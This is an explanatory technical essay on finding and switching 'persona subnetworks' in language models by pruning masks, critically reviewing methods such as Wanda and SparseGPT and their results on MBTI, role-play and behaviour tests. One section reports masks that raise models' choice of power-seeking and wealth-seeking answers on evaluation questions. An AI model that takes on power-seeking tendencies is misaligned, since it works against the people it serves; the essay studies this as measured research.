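# Finding and changing the parameters that carry personality in language models

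## What it means for a trait to sit in part of a network

A large language model is a neural network that continues text piece by piece, and one trained model can write as many different characters. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment in which researchers had language models play more than 275 roles, including teacher, chef, philosopher and trickster. The researchers changed only the instructions at the start of the text, so the numbers stored in each model stayed the same for every role.

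In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that each character already has its own part of the network, a subset of the parameters that produces the character when the rest are turned off, and that this part can be isolated without any training. In *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) start from the weaker hypothesis that a given character needs only a fraction of the model's capacity. This could be true even if every character needed mostly the same parameters.

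In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can instead represent a concept across many units at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this idea in its survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. If traits are represented this way, extraversion need not have its own location in the network.

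### Weights, activations and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the running vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. A layer makes two additions. Its attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, so that a "she" late in a paragraph can draw on a name near the beginning. Its MLP block, also known as the feed-forward block, then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, with $x$ for the vector that enters the layer:

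$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Since the blocks only ever add to the stream, researchers can work out how much any one of them contributed to the final output.

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers fixed by training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text. If a user asks the model to talk like a pirate and then like a judge, only the activations change. So saying that a persona sits in the weights means that it is present in the model even when nobody has asked for it.

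The MLP block is where most of the searching happens. In its simplest form it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, $\sigma$ applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and $W_{\text{out}}$ returns the result to the original length. Each number in the expanded vector is the activation of one neuron. One column of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming vector. The block then multiplies one row of $W_{\text{out}}$ by that response and adds the result to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed interpreting these pairs as a memory, with the column as the "key" and the row as the "value" (unrelated to moral values).

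A neuron is therefore a set of weights, so a list of neurons is also a list of parameters. Kim and colleagues point out that fixing a neuron's activation at zero is equivalent to deleting its column from the first matrix and its row from the second. Neurons in recent models such as Llama and Gemma have one more weight vector, with two on the input side and one on the output side, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

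According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons in each MLP block. Each neuron has 12,288 weights, and the model has 458,752 neurons in all. The MLP blocks hold about 81% of the weights in the layers. A researcher who identifies 1,000 neurons, roughly 0.2% of the total, has picked out about 12 million weights.

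A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of a network stay on, and those parts form the subnetwork. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes weight-subnetworks, which lack certain individual weights, from neuron-subnetworks, which lack whole neurons. Ye and colleagues work with weight-subnetworks, and Kim and colleagues work with neuron-subnetworks. A weight mask is much finer because it can cut some of a neuron's inputs and keep the others. A figure like "60% switched off" therefore refers to 60% of the weights under a weight mask, but 60% of the neurons under a neuron mask.

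Neurons are also hard to interpret individually. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls "smearing". Zhang and colleagues note that a single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated concepts. A list of "extraversion neurons" will probably include some that also respond to things other than extraversion.

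### Traits, personas and values

A trait is a stable tendency in how a model answers or acts. Examples are extraversion, power-seeking and sycophancy, which is the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the merits. A persona is a whole character, made up of many traits together with facts and a manner of speech. The persona of Dr Watson includes the trait of loyalty, but also medical training, a friend called Holmes and a Victorian vocabulary. A value is a kind of trait, a tendency to treat some things as more important than others, such as honesty over tact.

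Researchers use these words loosely. Ye and colleagues, for example, apply "persona" to power-seeking, personality types and characters from *Friends*. These differences affect what a result shows. A subset of weights that makes a model sound like Watson may mostly encode vocabulary and plot, in which case success with Watson is weak evidence about loyalty.

Most experimenters borrow a scheme of traits from human psychology. The standard one is the Big Five, which places a person on five scales. Lambert describes the two ends of each scale: openness (inventive or consistent), conscientiousness (dependable or careless), extraversion (outgoing or solitary), agreeableness (compassionate or self-interested) and neuroticism (nervous or calm).

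The Myers–Briggs scheme, or MBTI, has four either-or axes instead: introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Taking one letter from each axis gives sixteen types, such as INFP. Ye and colleagues use it, though they acknowledge that it is not a validated test. It is useful for this kind of work because it supplies ready-made opposites, as well as similar types, such as INFP and INFJ, that researchers can use to test how finely a method separates characters. Whether either questionnaire measures anything in a language model is a separate question.

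### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

The idea of a ready-made subnetwork comes from pruning, which began as a way to shrink networks and reduce the computation they need. Engineers train a network, delete the weights that seem to matter least (in the simplest version, those closest to zero), and often train the rest a little more. This can remove over 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy. Puzzlingly, the smaller networks that remained trained badly when started from scratch.

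Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way round this. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, which yields a mask $m$.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and train this smaller network on its own.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that any such network has a mask that keeps far fewer weights and still lets the network $m \odot \theta_0$ (the starting weights with the masked ones set to zero) train to at least the same accuracy in at most the same number of steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They found tickets at 10–20% of the original size or less. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its best point in training 38% sooner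 than the full network, and the advantage disappeared only at 3.6%. When they kept the masks but drew new random starting values, the tickets learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning, so the pattern of connections could not explain the result without the original starting values.

These results came from small image-classification tasks, and in the deeper networks the method found tickets only with a carefully chosen learning rate. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that researchers have found such subnetworks after briefly training the full network, but nobody has shown that they exist in general at random initialization. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge that the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis but that it has not led to a practical method. They quote Frankle himself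 as saying that people should no longer research lottery tickets.

Ye and colleagues present their work as an extension of this idea, with several winning tickets, one per persona, inside a single trained model. The analogy is loose, because a winning ticket in the original sense has to be trained before it can do anything, while a persona subnetwork has to work immediately with the trained weights unchanged. It also has to produce text that sounds like a particular persona, not just match the full network's accuracy.

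The closer comparison is the "strong" lottery ticket, which *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes as a subnetwork of a random network that already performs well without any weight training. The survey reports a proof that any network can be obtained by pruning a random one that is twice as deep and somewhat wider, and Malach and colleagues conclude that pruning a random network is essentially as powerful as training the weights.

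A random network has learned nothing, yet the right mask turns it into a competent classifier, so the competence must have come from the data used to choose the mask. Similarly, finding a mask that makes a language model sound introverted does not establish that the model already contained an introverted personality. A mask optimised over many rounds against example answers can add a lot of new information, so it is weaker evidence of an existing trait than a mask computed from simple averages, which can add less.

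### Sufficient, necessary, selective

Suppose a search has returned a subset of weights for extraversion. There are three different things one might then claim about it:

- The subset is *sufficient* if the model still shows the trait with everything outside the subset switched off.
- It is *necessary* if the trait goes away when the subset is off and everything else is on.
- It is *selective* if switching it on or off changes this trait and leaves other traits, fluency and knowledge about where they were.

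If $\theta$ is the trained weights and $m$ is the mask, the first claim is about how $\theta \odot m$ behaves and the second is about how $\theta \odot (1-m)$ behaves. These are different networks, so measuring one doesn't show how the other behaves. Testing the third claim requires measuring things other than extraversion.

A hypothetical model scores 8 out of 10 for extraversion, and it still scores 8 when it runs on only 40% of its weights. That subset is therefore sufficient for the trait. When researchers switch those weights off and keep the other 60%, the model scores 7. The subset is therefore not necessary, because the remaining weights can evidently produce the same chatty answers. If the researchers had run only the first test, they might have wrongly concluded that extraversion sits only in the first subset.

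Sufficiency is also easy to achieve with a large subset. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a mask that keeps 40% of the weights in the layers, as some of Ye and colleagues' masks do, keeps about 2.8 billion weights, which could also hold grammar, general knowledge and every other trait. Necessity can be easy to achieve too, since switching off a model's whole final layer might well remove both extraversion and the ability to write a sentence. Selectivity is harder to achieve, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a trait has its own part of the network.

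A subset can pass at one scale and fail at another. Ye and colleagues describe a single layer's contribution to a persona as "causally necessary but not individually sufficient", as we would expect if the persona depends on several layers together.

### How much two subsets overlap

If two traits have separate parts, their masks should have little in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number in either:

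$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. A bare value is hard to interpret, however, because big subsets overlap by accident. Suppose two masks each keep a share $k$ of the weights, picked at random. A given weight is in both with probability $k^2$ and in at least one with probability $2k - k^2$, so the overlap to expect is

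$$\frac{k^2}{2k-k^2} = \frac{k}{2-k}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.25 for two masks that each keep 40% of the weights, 0.6 for masks that keep 75%, and about 0.005 for two lists that each name 1% of the neurons. An overlap of 0.25 would therefore be remarkable for two such lists but not for two 40% masks. Two 75% masks cannot have an overlap below 0.5, whatever method produced them, because they must share at least half of all the weights.

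Overlap above chance between two traits' masks is weak evidence that the traits share weights. The chance level assumes that every weight is equally likely to end up in a mask, but many pruning rules favour large weights whatever the text. For that reason alone, masks computed from two unrelated texts, such as a cookery book and a tax form, could overlap well above chance. A better comparison is the overlap of each trait's mask with one computed in the same way from neutral text.

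## Computing a persona mask from activation statistics

Ye et al. (ICLR 2026) compute a persona mask in minutes with a pruning rule that engineers use to shrink models. Engineers usually run the rule on general web text to preserve all of the model's abilities. Ye et al. instead run it on text written in the manner of one persona and treat the remaining weights as that persona's subnetwork.

### From persona texts to a mask

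Each persona needs a set of calibration data, which consists of prompts paired with answers that fit the persona. An introvert's set might include a question about weekend plans and an answer about staying in with a book. The stated goal is a mask that makes these answers as probable as possible while switching off a chosen share $\rho$ of the weights. Looking for the best such mask directly would take many rounds of optimisation, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, who learn their masks by gradient descent. Ye and colleagues take a shortcut:

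1. Run 128 randomly chosen sentences from the persona's set through the model, with a maximum length of 512 tokens.
2. For each weight matrix, measure how large each input $h_j$ is, ignoring its sign, and average over the texts: $A_p[j] = \mathbb{E}\big[|h_j(x)|\big]$.
3. Score every weight by its own size times the average size of its input: $S^p_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot A_p[j]$.
4. In each row, keep the share $1-\rho$ of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.

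Here each row holds all the weights that contribute to one output, and each column holds all the weights that multiply one input. This is the transpose of the layout in the MLP formula above. The inputs are neurons only for the last matrix in each MLP block. For most of the other matrices, they are entries of the vector from the residual stream.

Ye and colleagues prune all the matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. They don't prune the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, or the output head, which turns the final vector into next-token predictions. Every layer normally gets the same sparsity. At 60% sparsity in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a row that takes input from the residual stream keeps 1,638 of its 4,096 weights, and a row that takes input from the MLP neurons keeps 5,734 of 14,336.

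As a small example, take one row with four weights, of which the mask keeps half, and two personas, A and B:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean input size, A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean input size, B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score, A | 0.18 | **0.50** | **0.60** | 0.08 |
| Score, B | **1.35** | **0.45** | 0.06 | 0.24 |

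A keeps weights 2 and 3, so its row becomes (0, −0.5, 0.3, 0). B keeps weights 1 and 2, so its row becomes (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). Weight 3 has the smallest magnitude of the four, but it ranks first for A because its input is so large on A's texts. Three weights are kept by at least one mask and one is kept by both, so the Jaccard overlap is one third. The chance formula also gives one third for two masks that each keep half the weights.

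Since every row loses the same share of its weights, the mask always covers the whole network evenly. If introversion depended only on weights in layer 12, this procedure would still return a mask with 40% of the weights in each of the 32 layers. The distribution of one mask's weights across layers therefore can't show where a trait is, and finding out would take a comparison between masks.

### Where the score comes from

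The score comes from Wanda, a pruning method that Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). The older method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. Sun and colleagues point out that this can delete important weights when inputs differ in scale. In $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the smaller weight may contribute more to the output if its input is much larger. Such differences in scale are common in language models. Above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the typical one, and the model predicts text much worse without them.

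Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5.68 for the full model, 17.29 after magnitude pruning and 7.26 after pruning with Wanda. Ranking weights within each row also helped, since ranking them by the same score across a whole layer gave a perplexity of 7.95.

Ye and colleagues follow Wanda except that they measure an input by its mean absolute value instead of its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squares). Suppose one input is 10 on a single token out of a hundred and zero on the rest, and another is 0.5 on every token. The first has the larger norm, 10 against 5, but the smaller mean, 0.1 against 0.5. A trait may show in only a few words of an answer, so the mean could miss inputs that are large only on those words. Sun and colleagues found that the L2 norm tended to work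 better, though they tested general pruning rather than personas.

Wanda is meant to change a layer's output as little as possible on the calibration text. A persona mask computed this way should therefore keep the model close to its original behaviour on introverted text, and it isn't obvious why that would make the model more introverted than before. Lambert's intuition is that the neurons least related to a persona push the model towards other personalities, so masking them strengthens the persona. But the score contains only the size of an input, not whether that input makes an introverted answer more or less likely.

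Another possible explanation is that pruning damages everything but damages introverted text least, so introverted answers become more likely relative to the alternatives. Results from ordinary pruning fit this explanation. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with Wanda, using web text for calibration. The pruned model retained about 81% of the full model's score on commonsense questions, 42% on general language tasks, 12% on mathematics and 1% on programming. Adding code, mathematics and commonsense questions to the calibration text raised the programming figure to about 15%. Calibration text does affect which abilities survive, but at this sparsity a lot is lost with any text.

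The persona's texts also have a limited effect on a Wanda-style mask, because they enter only through the averages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 850,000 distinct averages for about 7 billion weights. Multiplying all the averages in a layer by the same number does not change the mask, since the ranking within each row stays the same. Where two personas have similar averages, their masks will differ mainly in weights close to the cut-off. The texts can therefore add little to the mask, which is a point in favour of Ye and colleagues, but much of any mask probably has nothing to do with the persona.

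### The SparseGPT variant

Ye and colleagues have a second version of their method, "Sparse", modelled on a more elaborate pruning method. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, choose both a mask $M$ and new values $\widehat{W}$ for the surviving weights, so as to minimise the change in a layer's output on the calibration inputs $X$:

$$\min_{M,\widehat{W}} \; \big\lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \big\rVert_2^2$$

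Solving this exactly is impractical for a large layer, so they remove weights step by step. If $H = XX^\top$, which records how inputs vary together, then removing weight $w_m$ from a row adds the error

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

After removing a weight, SparseGPT adjusts others in the same row to compensate. If two inputs are nearly always equal and have weights 0.5 and 0.3, it can delete the second weight and raise the first to about 0.8, with almost no change to the output. Wanda would leave the first at 0.5. SparseGPT works through the matrix in blocks of 128 columns, choosing which weights to remove from one block and updating the rest before moving on.

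Ye and colleagues simplify this by keeping only the diagonal of $H$, which holds the average square of each input, plus a small constant for numerical stability. Sun and colleagues show what follows from that simplification. Without the constant, the SparseGPT error becomes

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \big(|w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2\big)^2$$

which is the Wanda score squared. Squaring doesn't change a ranking, so on paper the two versions should choose nearly the same weights if they rank them within the same rows. Yet Ye and colleagues report noticeably different masks and success rates for the two. One possible reason is that their code follows the original SparseGPT more closely than their formula does. Their appendix mentions SparseGPT pruning in 128-column blocks, as in the original, but doesn't settle whether the surviving weights change too.

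Whether pruning changes the surviving weights matters for the claim that the persona was already in the model. Sun and colleagues stress that Wanda's subnetworks consist of the exact trained weights, whereas SparseGPT's are only close to them. If the calibration text also sets new values for the surviving weights, it can affect the result through those values as well as through the choice of which weights to keep. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity, the overall score varied with the calibration text by 18.8 points under SparseGPT and by 4.4 under Wanda. They think the weight updates may explain the difference but say they haven't tested this directly. Until someone checks whether the "Sparse" masks work on unchanged weights, the Wanda results are clearer evidence for the claim.

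### Contrastive pruning for opposed personas

The plain method computes each mask separately, so two opposite personas, such as one that seeks wealth and one that rejects it, may end up with much the same weights. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes test questions for wealth-seeking with two options, one that puts personal monetary gain first and one that doesn't, such as declining payment. Texts that seek wealth and texts that reject it are both about money, so a plain mask for either will tend to keep weights that are active whenever money comes up.

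Ye and colleagues therefore add a contrastive version, which scores a weight by how differently its input behaves on the two sets of texts. For personas $p_+$ and $p_-$, with mean activations $\mu$ and variances $\sigma$, the Wanda variant is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^{p_+}_{ij} - \mu^{p_-}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sigma^{p_+}_{ij} + \sigma^{p_-}_{ij} + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

The fraction is a standardised difference, so a gap of 0.5 between the means counts for more in an input that varies little than in one that varies a lot. The function $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, or to a small value in a smoother version, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For the opposite persona, the two means are swapped.

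In the four-weight example, suppose the two variances add up to 1 for every input, so that the denominator is 1. The differences between A and B are −1.3, 0.1, 1.8 and −0.2:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive score, A | 0 | **0.05** | **0.54** | 0 |
| Contrastive score, B | **1.17** | 0 | 0 | **0.16** |

A still keeps weights 2 and 3, but B now keeps 1 and 4, and the overlap falls from one third to zero. B has swapped weight 2, which had a plain score of 0.45 on B's texts, for weight 4, which had only 0.24. B's mask is now more distinctive, but it is a worse approximation of how the full model processes B's texts.

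The contrastive version of "Sparse" starts from the two plain scores and normalises them. Going by the formula, it divides each score by the total for its row and takes the absolute difference between the two personas:

$$C_{ij} = \big|\tilde S^{p_+}_{ij} - \tilde S^{p_-}_{ij}\big|, \qquad \tilde S^p_{ij} = \frac{S^p_{ij}}{\sum_k S^p_{ik}}$$

With the plain scores from the example, weight 1 makes up 13% of A's total and 64% of B's, so its $C$ is 0.51. The other three weights get 0.15, 0.41 and 0.06. Normalising prevents one persona from scoring higher on every weight just because its texts produce larger activations. Because $C$ has no sign, it shows how strongly a weight separates the personas but not which one the weight belongs to, so the method needs another rule to assign each weight to a persona.

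Ye and colleagues describe that rule in two ways. In the main text, each weight goes to the persona with the larger score. In the appendix, they build the "seek" mask first and then exclude its weights from the "reject" mask. The two versions can give different results. With the plain scores above, if A's mask is built first, it gets weights 2 and 3, and B's gets 1 and 4. If B's is built first, it gets 1 and 2, and A's gets 3 and 4. The appendix's rule always assigns weights to "seek" first, so any comparison between a seek mask and its reject mask is slightly uneven.

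Either way, the rule makes the masks disjoint, so a low overlap between contrastive masks isn't evidence that the two personas are separate in the model itself. The rule can't fully separate masks that each keep more than half the weights, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masks at 40% sparsity overlap.

Contrastive pruning probably hurts fluency and knowledge more than plain pruning does. Weights that handle grammar should be about equally active for both personas, so they get contrastive scores near zero and are among the first to be removed. Ye and colleagues tested general ability with the plain Wanda and Sparse masks but not with the contrastive ones. Lambert worries that even the plain method, which turns off up to 60% of the connections, could harm reasoning or factual recall in ways that coarse benchmarks miss. In his lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, he adds that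 he doesn't think the approach is scalable yet.

### Swapping, softening and mixing masks

To use a persona, Ye and colleagues multiply each weight matrix by its mask while the model runs:

$$y = (W \odot M^p)\,x + b$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset that some layers add. The stored weights stay as they were, so changing persona only means loading another mask. A mask takes one bit per weight, or roughly 0.9 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, against about 14 gigabytes for the weights themselves at the usual 16 bits each. Ye and colleagues also present the sparsity as a way to save computation, but zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix don't automatically make it faster. The speed-ups that Sun and colleagues measured came from a regular pattern, two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which Nvidia's chips can exploit.

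A mask can also be softened. Instead of multiplying the unselected weights by zero, one can multiply them by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = M^p + \gamma\,(1 - M^p)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, A's plain mask turns the example row into (0.45, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4). Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the ordinary hard mask, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the full model returns. Each softened matrix is a weighted average of the full matrix and the hard-masked one, since $W \odot G = \gamma W + (1-\gamma)(W \odot M^p)$. Ye and colleagues offer the soft mask as an option but report no results for $\gamma$ above zero. Testing such values would be useful because a trait that faded smoothly as $\gamma$ rose would be easier to attribute to the selected weights than one that appeared only when the network was heavily damaged.

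They did test mixing. They took the 70% of the introversion subnetwork's parameters with the largest magnitudes, added the top 30% from the thinking subnetwork, and gave the combined model an MBTI questionnaire. (The text names introversion twice, but the results are labelled as introversion and thinking.) The scores for the two ends of each axis were:

| | Introversion / extraversion | Sensing / intuition | Thinking / feeling | Perceiving / judging |
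|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 / 9 | 5 / 15 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 10 |
| Mixed mask | 8 / 6 | 7 / 13 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 |

Introversion rose by three points and thinking by two, as intended. Ye and colleagues conclude that the method allows fine-grained, continuous control and leaves the other axes close to the base model. But sensing, which they weren't trying to change, also rose by two points. They used a single random seed, so they can't tell whether a two-point shift is more than noise. To show continuous control, they would also need to test several mixes, such as 90/10, 70/30 and 50/50, and find that the scores change with the proportions. They report only one mix.

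## What the extracted persona masks do

Ye and colleagues had masked models choose between power-seeking answers and their opposites, pick what a fictional character would say, and fill in an MBTI questionnaire. Most experiments used Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, and a few used Qwen2.5-14B. They compared the masks with prompting, which describes the persona in the model's instructions, and with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant examples of the persona and adds them to the input. Some comparisons also included supervised fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on persona examples.

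### Seeking power and wealth

The questions come from a collection that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in 2023. Each has one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite. Accuracy appears to be the percentage of questions on which the model picks the target answer:

| | Power, Llama-2-13B | Wealth, Llama-2-13B | Hallucination, Llama-2-13B | Power, Llama-3-8B | Wealth, Llama-3-8B | Hallucination, Llama-3-8B |
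|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 41.0 | 44.0 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 63.5 |
| RAG | 45.5 | 50.5 | 64.5 | 52.5 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| Wanda mask | 51.5 | 54.5 | 89.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 86.0 |
| Sparse mask | 52.0 | 58.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 | 65.5 | 87.5 |
| Contrastive Wanda | 54.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| Contrastive Sparse | 56.5 | 64.5 | 96.0 | 60.5 | 66.0 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

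Every contrastive mask scored higher than the plain mask of the same kind. This was also true on Qwen2.5-14B, where the best masks scored 58.0 for power and 67.5 for wealth, compared with 44.5 and 46.0 for prompting. On both Llama models, fine-tuning scored higher than every mask.

Ye and colleagues emphasise the gain over prompting, which is 15.5 points for power-seeking on Llama-2-13B. But they describe the task as binary, so random guessing would score 50%. The best mask scores only 6.5 points above that, and the prompted model scores 9 points below it. All the scores are multiples of half a point, so there were probably 200 questions. With 200 questions, guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so none of the four Llama-2-13B masks clearly beats guessing on power-seeking. The contrastive masks do beat it on wealth-seeking, and the hallucination scores are far too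 high to be luck.

The table also has no row for the full model without a mask or a persona prompt. If Llama-2-13B picks the power-seeking answer 55% of the time without either, the best mask has almost no effect on that behavior.

Prompting is also a weak baseline here. In a separate comparison of wealth-seeking, Ye and colleagues list scores for the base version of Llama-2-13B that exactly match the ones above, so the main results seem to come from a model not trained to follow instructions. It isn't surprising that such a model doesn't follow an instruction to seek wealth. On the instruction-tuned version, the four masks scored 59.5, 59.0, 70.5 and 65.0, in the order of the table. Ye and colleagues take this as even stronger separation between personas, though two of the four gains are only half a point, or one question. They don't report how well prompting works on the instruction-tuned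 version, the comparison most relevant to someone choosing between the methods.

Their sample answers are also mixed. Asked whether profit is a company's most important goal, the model with the plain Wanda mask answers that it should be the primary goal. With the contrastive Wanda mask, the model answers only that profit should be "one of its primary goals", even though Ye and colleagues present contrastive pruning as amplifying the effect.

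### Playing characters from scripts

RoleAgentBench is a set of role-playing dialogues from films, plays and television. The model has to choose the reply that fits its character. Ye and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| | Prompting, Llama-2-13B | Prompting, Llama-3-8B | RAG, Llama-2-13B | RAG, Llama-3-8B | Wanda, Llama-2-13B | Wanda, Llama-3-8B | Sparse, Llama-2-13B | Sparse, Llama-3-8B |
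|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends* | 18.37 | 18.37 | 23.47 | 30.61 | 39.80 | 45.91 | 41.84 | 51.02 |
| *Harry Potter* | 42.06 | 42.06 | 45.24 | 47.62 | 48.41 | 54.76 | 50.00 | 53.97 |
| *Sherlock* | 42.11 | 42.11 | 44.74 | 50.00 | 52.63 | 63.16 | 55.26 | 60.53 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 29.55 | 29.55 | 34.09 | 34.09 | 52.94 | 55.88 | 50.00 | 61.76 |
| *The Merchant of Venice* | 41.67 | 41.67 | 45.83 | 45.83 | 50.00 | 62.50 | 54.17 | 70.83 |

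The masks beat prompting and RAG on every script. However, the two models' prompting scores are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts. This would hardly ever happen by chance, so one row of scores is probably a copy of the other, and at least one model's gains over prompting are unreliable.

The percentages are consistent with about 98 questions for *Friends*, 126 for *Harry Potter*, 38 for *Sherlock* and 24 for *The Merchant of Venice*. The highest score in the table, 70.83%, is therefore 17 right answers out of 24, compared with 10 for prompting. The *Friends* result is more solid, since the Sparse mask raised Llama-2-13B from 18 right answers to 41 out of 98. On *The Big Bang Theory*, the prompting and RAG scores fit 44 questions but the mask scores fit 34 instead, so the methods may not have answered the same questions. Ye and colleagues don't state how many options each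 question has, so the chance level is unknown.

Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of calibration data. Increasing it from 5 examples to 100 raised accuracy from 29.6% to 36.7% on *Friends* and from 31.8% to 50.0% on *The Big Bang Theory*. The column labelled *Sherlock* rises from 39.7% to 50.8%, but its scores fit the 126 *Harry Potter* questions rather than the 38 for *Sherlock*. They conclude that about 20 examples are enough, because the next 80 add only three to five points.

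The rise is some evidence that the persona's texts matter, but more text of any kind would make the activation averages more accurate and might produce a less damaged model. Repeating the test with 5 to 100 neutral texts would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Switching between sixteen types

On the MBTI test, Ye and colleagues measured how often a mask converted the model to the intended type. Wanda did best at 40% sparsity, where it succeeded for 11 of the 16 types (68.75%), and fell to 7 types at 60%. Sparse peaked at 60% sparsity with 12 types (75%) and declined only slightly at 80%.

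This is the best evidence in the paper that the calibration texts have a specific effect. If a mask's effect came only from pruning damage, all sixteen masks would push the model towards much the same type, and only one could produce its intended type. The coin-flip problem doesn't arise here because the masks serve as controls for one another.

Some caution is still warranted because Ye and colleagues don't define success. A rule that required all four letters to be right would be much stricter than one that required the scores to move in the right direction. Their calibration texts and questionnaire also follow the same earlier MBTI project, so shared wording may make success easier. The result at 80% sparsity is odd too, because Xu and colleagues found that Wanda at 60% sparsity destroyed nearly all of a similar model's programming ability. If a model with a fifth of its weights left can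 still come out as the right type, the questionnaire may be measuring something quite shallow.

For five of the types, Ye and colleagues list the margin on each axis, meaning the score for one letter minus the score for its opposite:

| Margin | Base model | INFP mask | ENFJ mask | ESFJ mask | INTP mask | INTJ mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I minus E | −2 | +9 | −3 | −4 | +5 | +3 |
| N minus S | +4 | +5 | +1 | −6 | +7 | +3 |
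| F minus T | +1 | +7 | +9 | +2 | −7 | −7 |
| P minus J | −3 | +5 | −4 | −6 | +2 | −12 |

All twenty margins have the right sign, including the eight where the mask had to reverse the base model's preference. Ye and colleagues also say the masks always strengthen the intended preference, but the ENFJ and INTJ masks weaken the lean towards N. The researchers prefer margins to raw scores because pruning lowers some of the raw scores, which they attribute to a shift in the scale of activations. But the scores look like counts of answers, so perhaps the pruned models left some questions unanswered. In the paper's other tables, the introversion and extraversion scores always add up to 14, and 14 two-way answers can't produce an odd margin such as 9.

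Ye and colleagues also asked masked models directly for their MBTI type. In the eight examples they print, each model names the intended type and describes it fluently. The examples include INFP, INFJ, ISTJ and ESTJ, even though they elsewhere cite INFJ–INFP and ISTJ–ESTJ as switches that fail. Unless the two results come from different models or settings, a mask can make a model name a type without making it answer a questionnaire as that type would.

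### How different the masks are

Masks for opposite ends of an MBTI axis turn out to be almost identical. Ye and colleagues report an "average differential mask ratio" for each axis at 60% sparsity:

| Axis | Difference (%) | Attention (%) | MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion / extraversion | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Feeling / thinking | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Judging / perceiving | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
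| Intuition / sensing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

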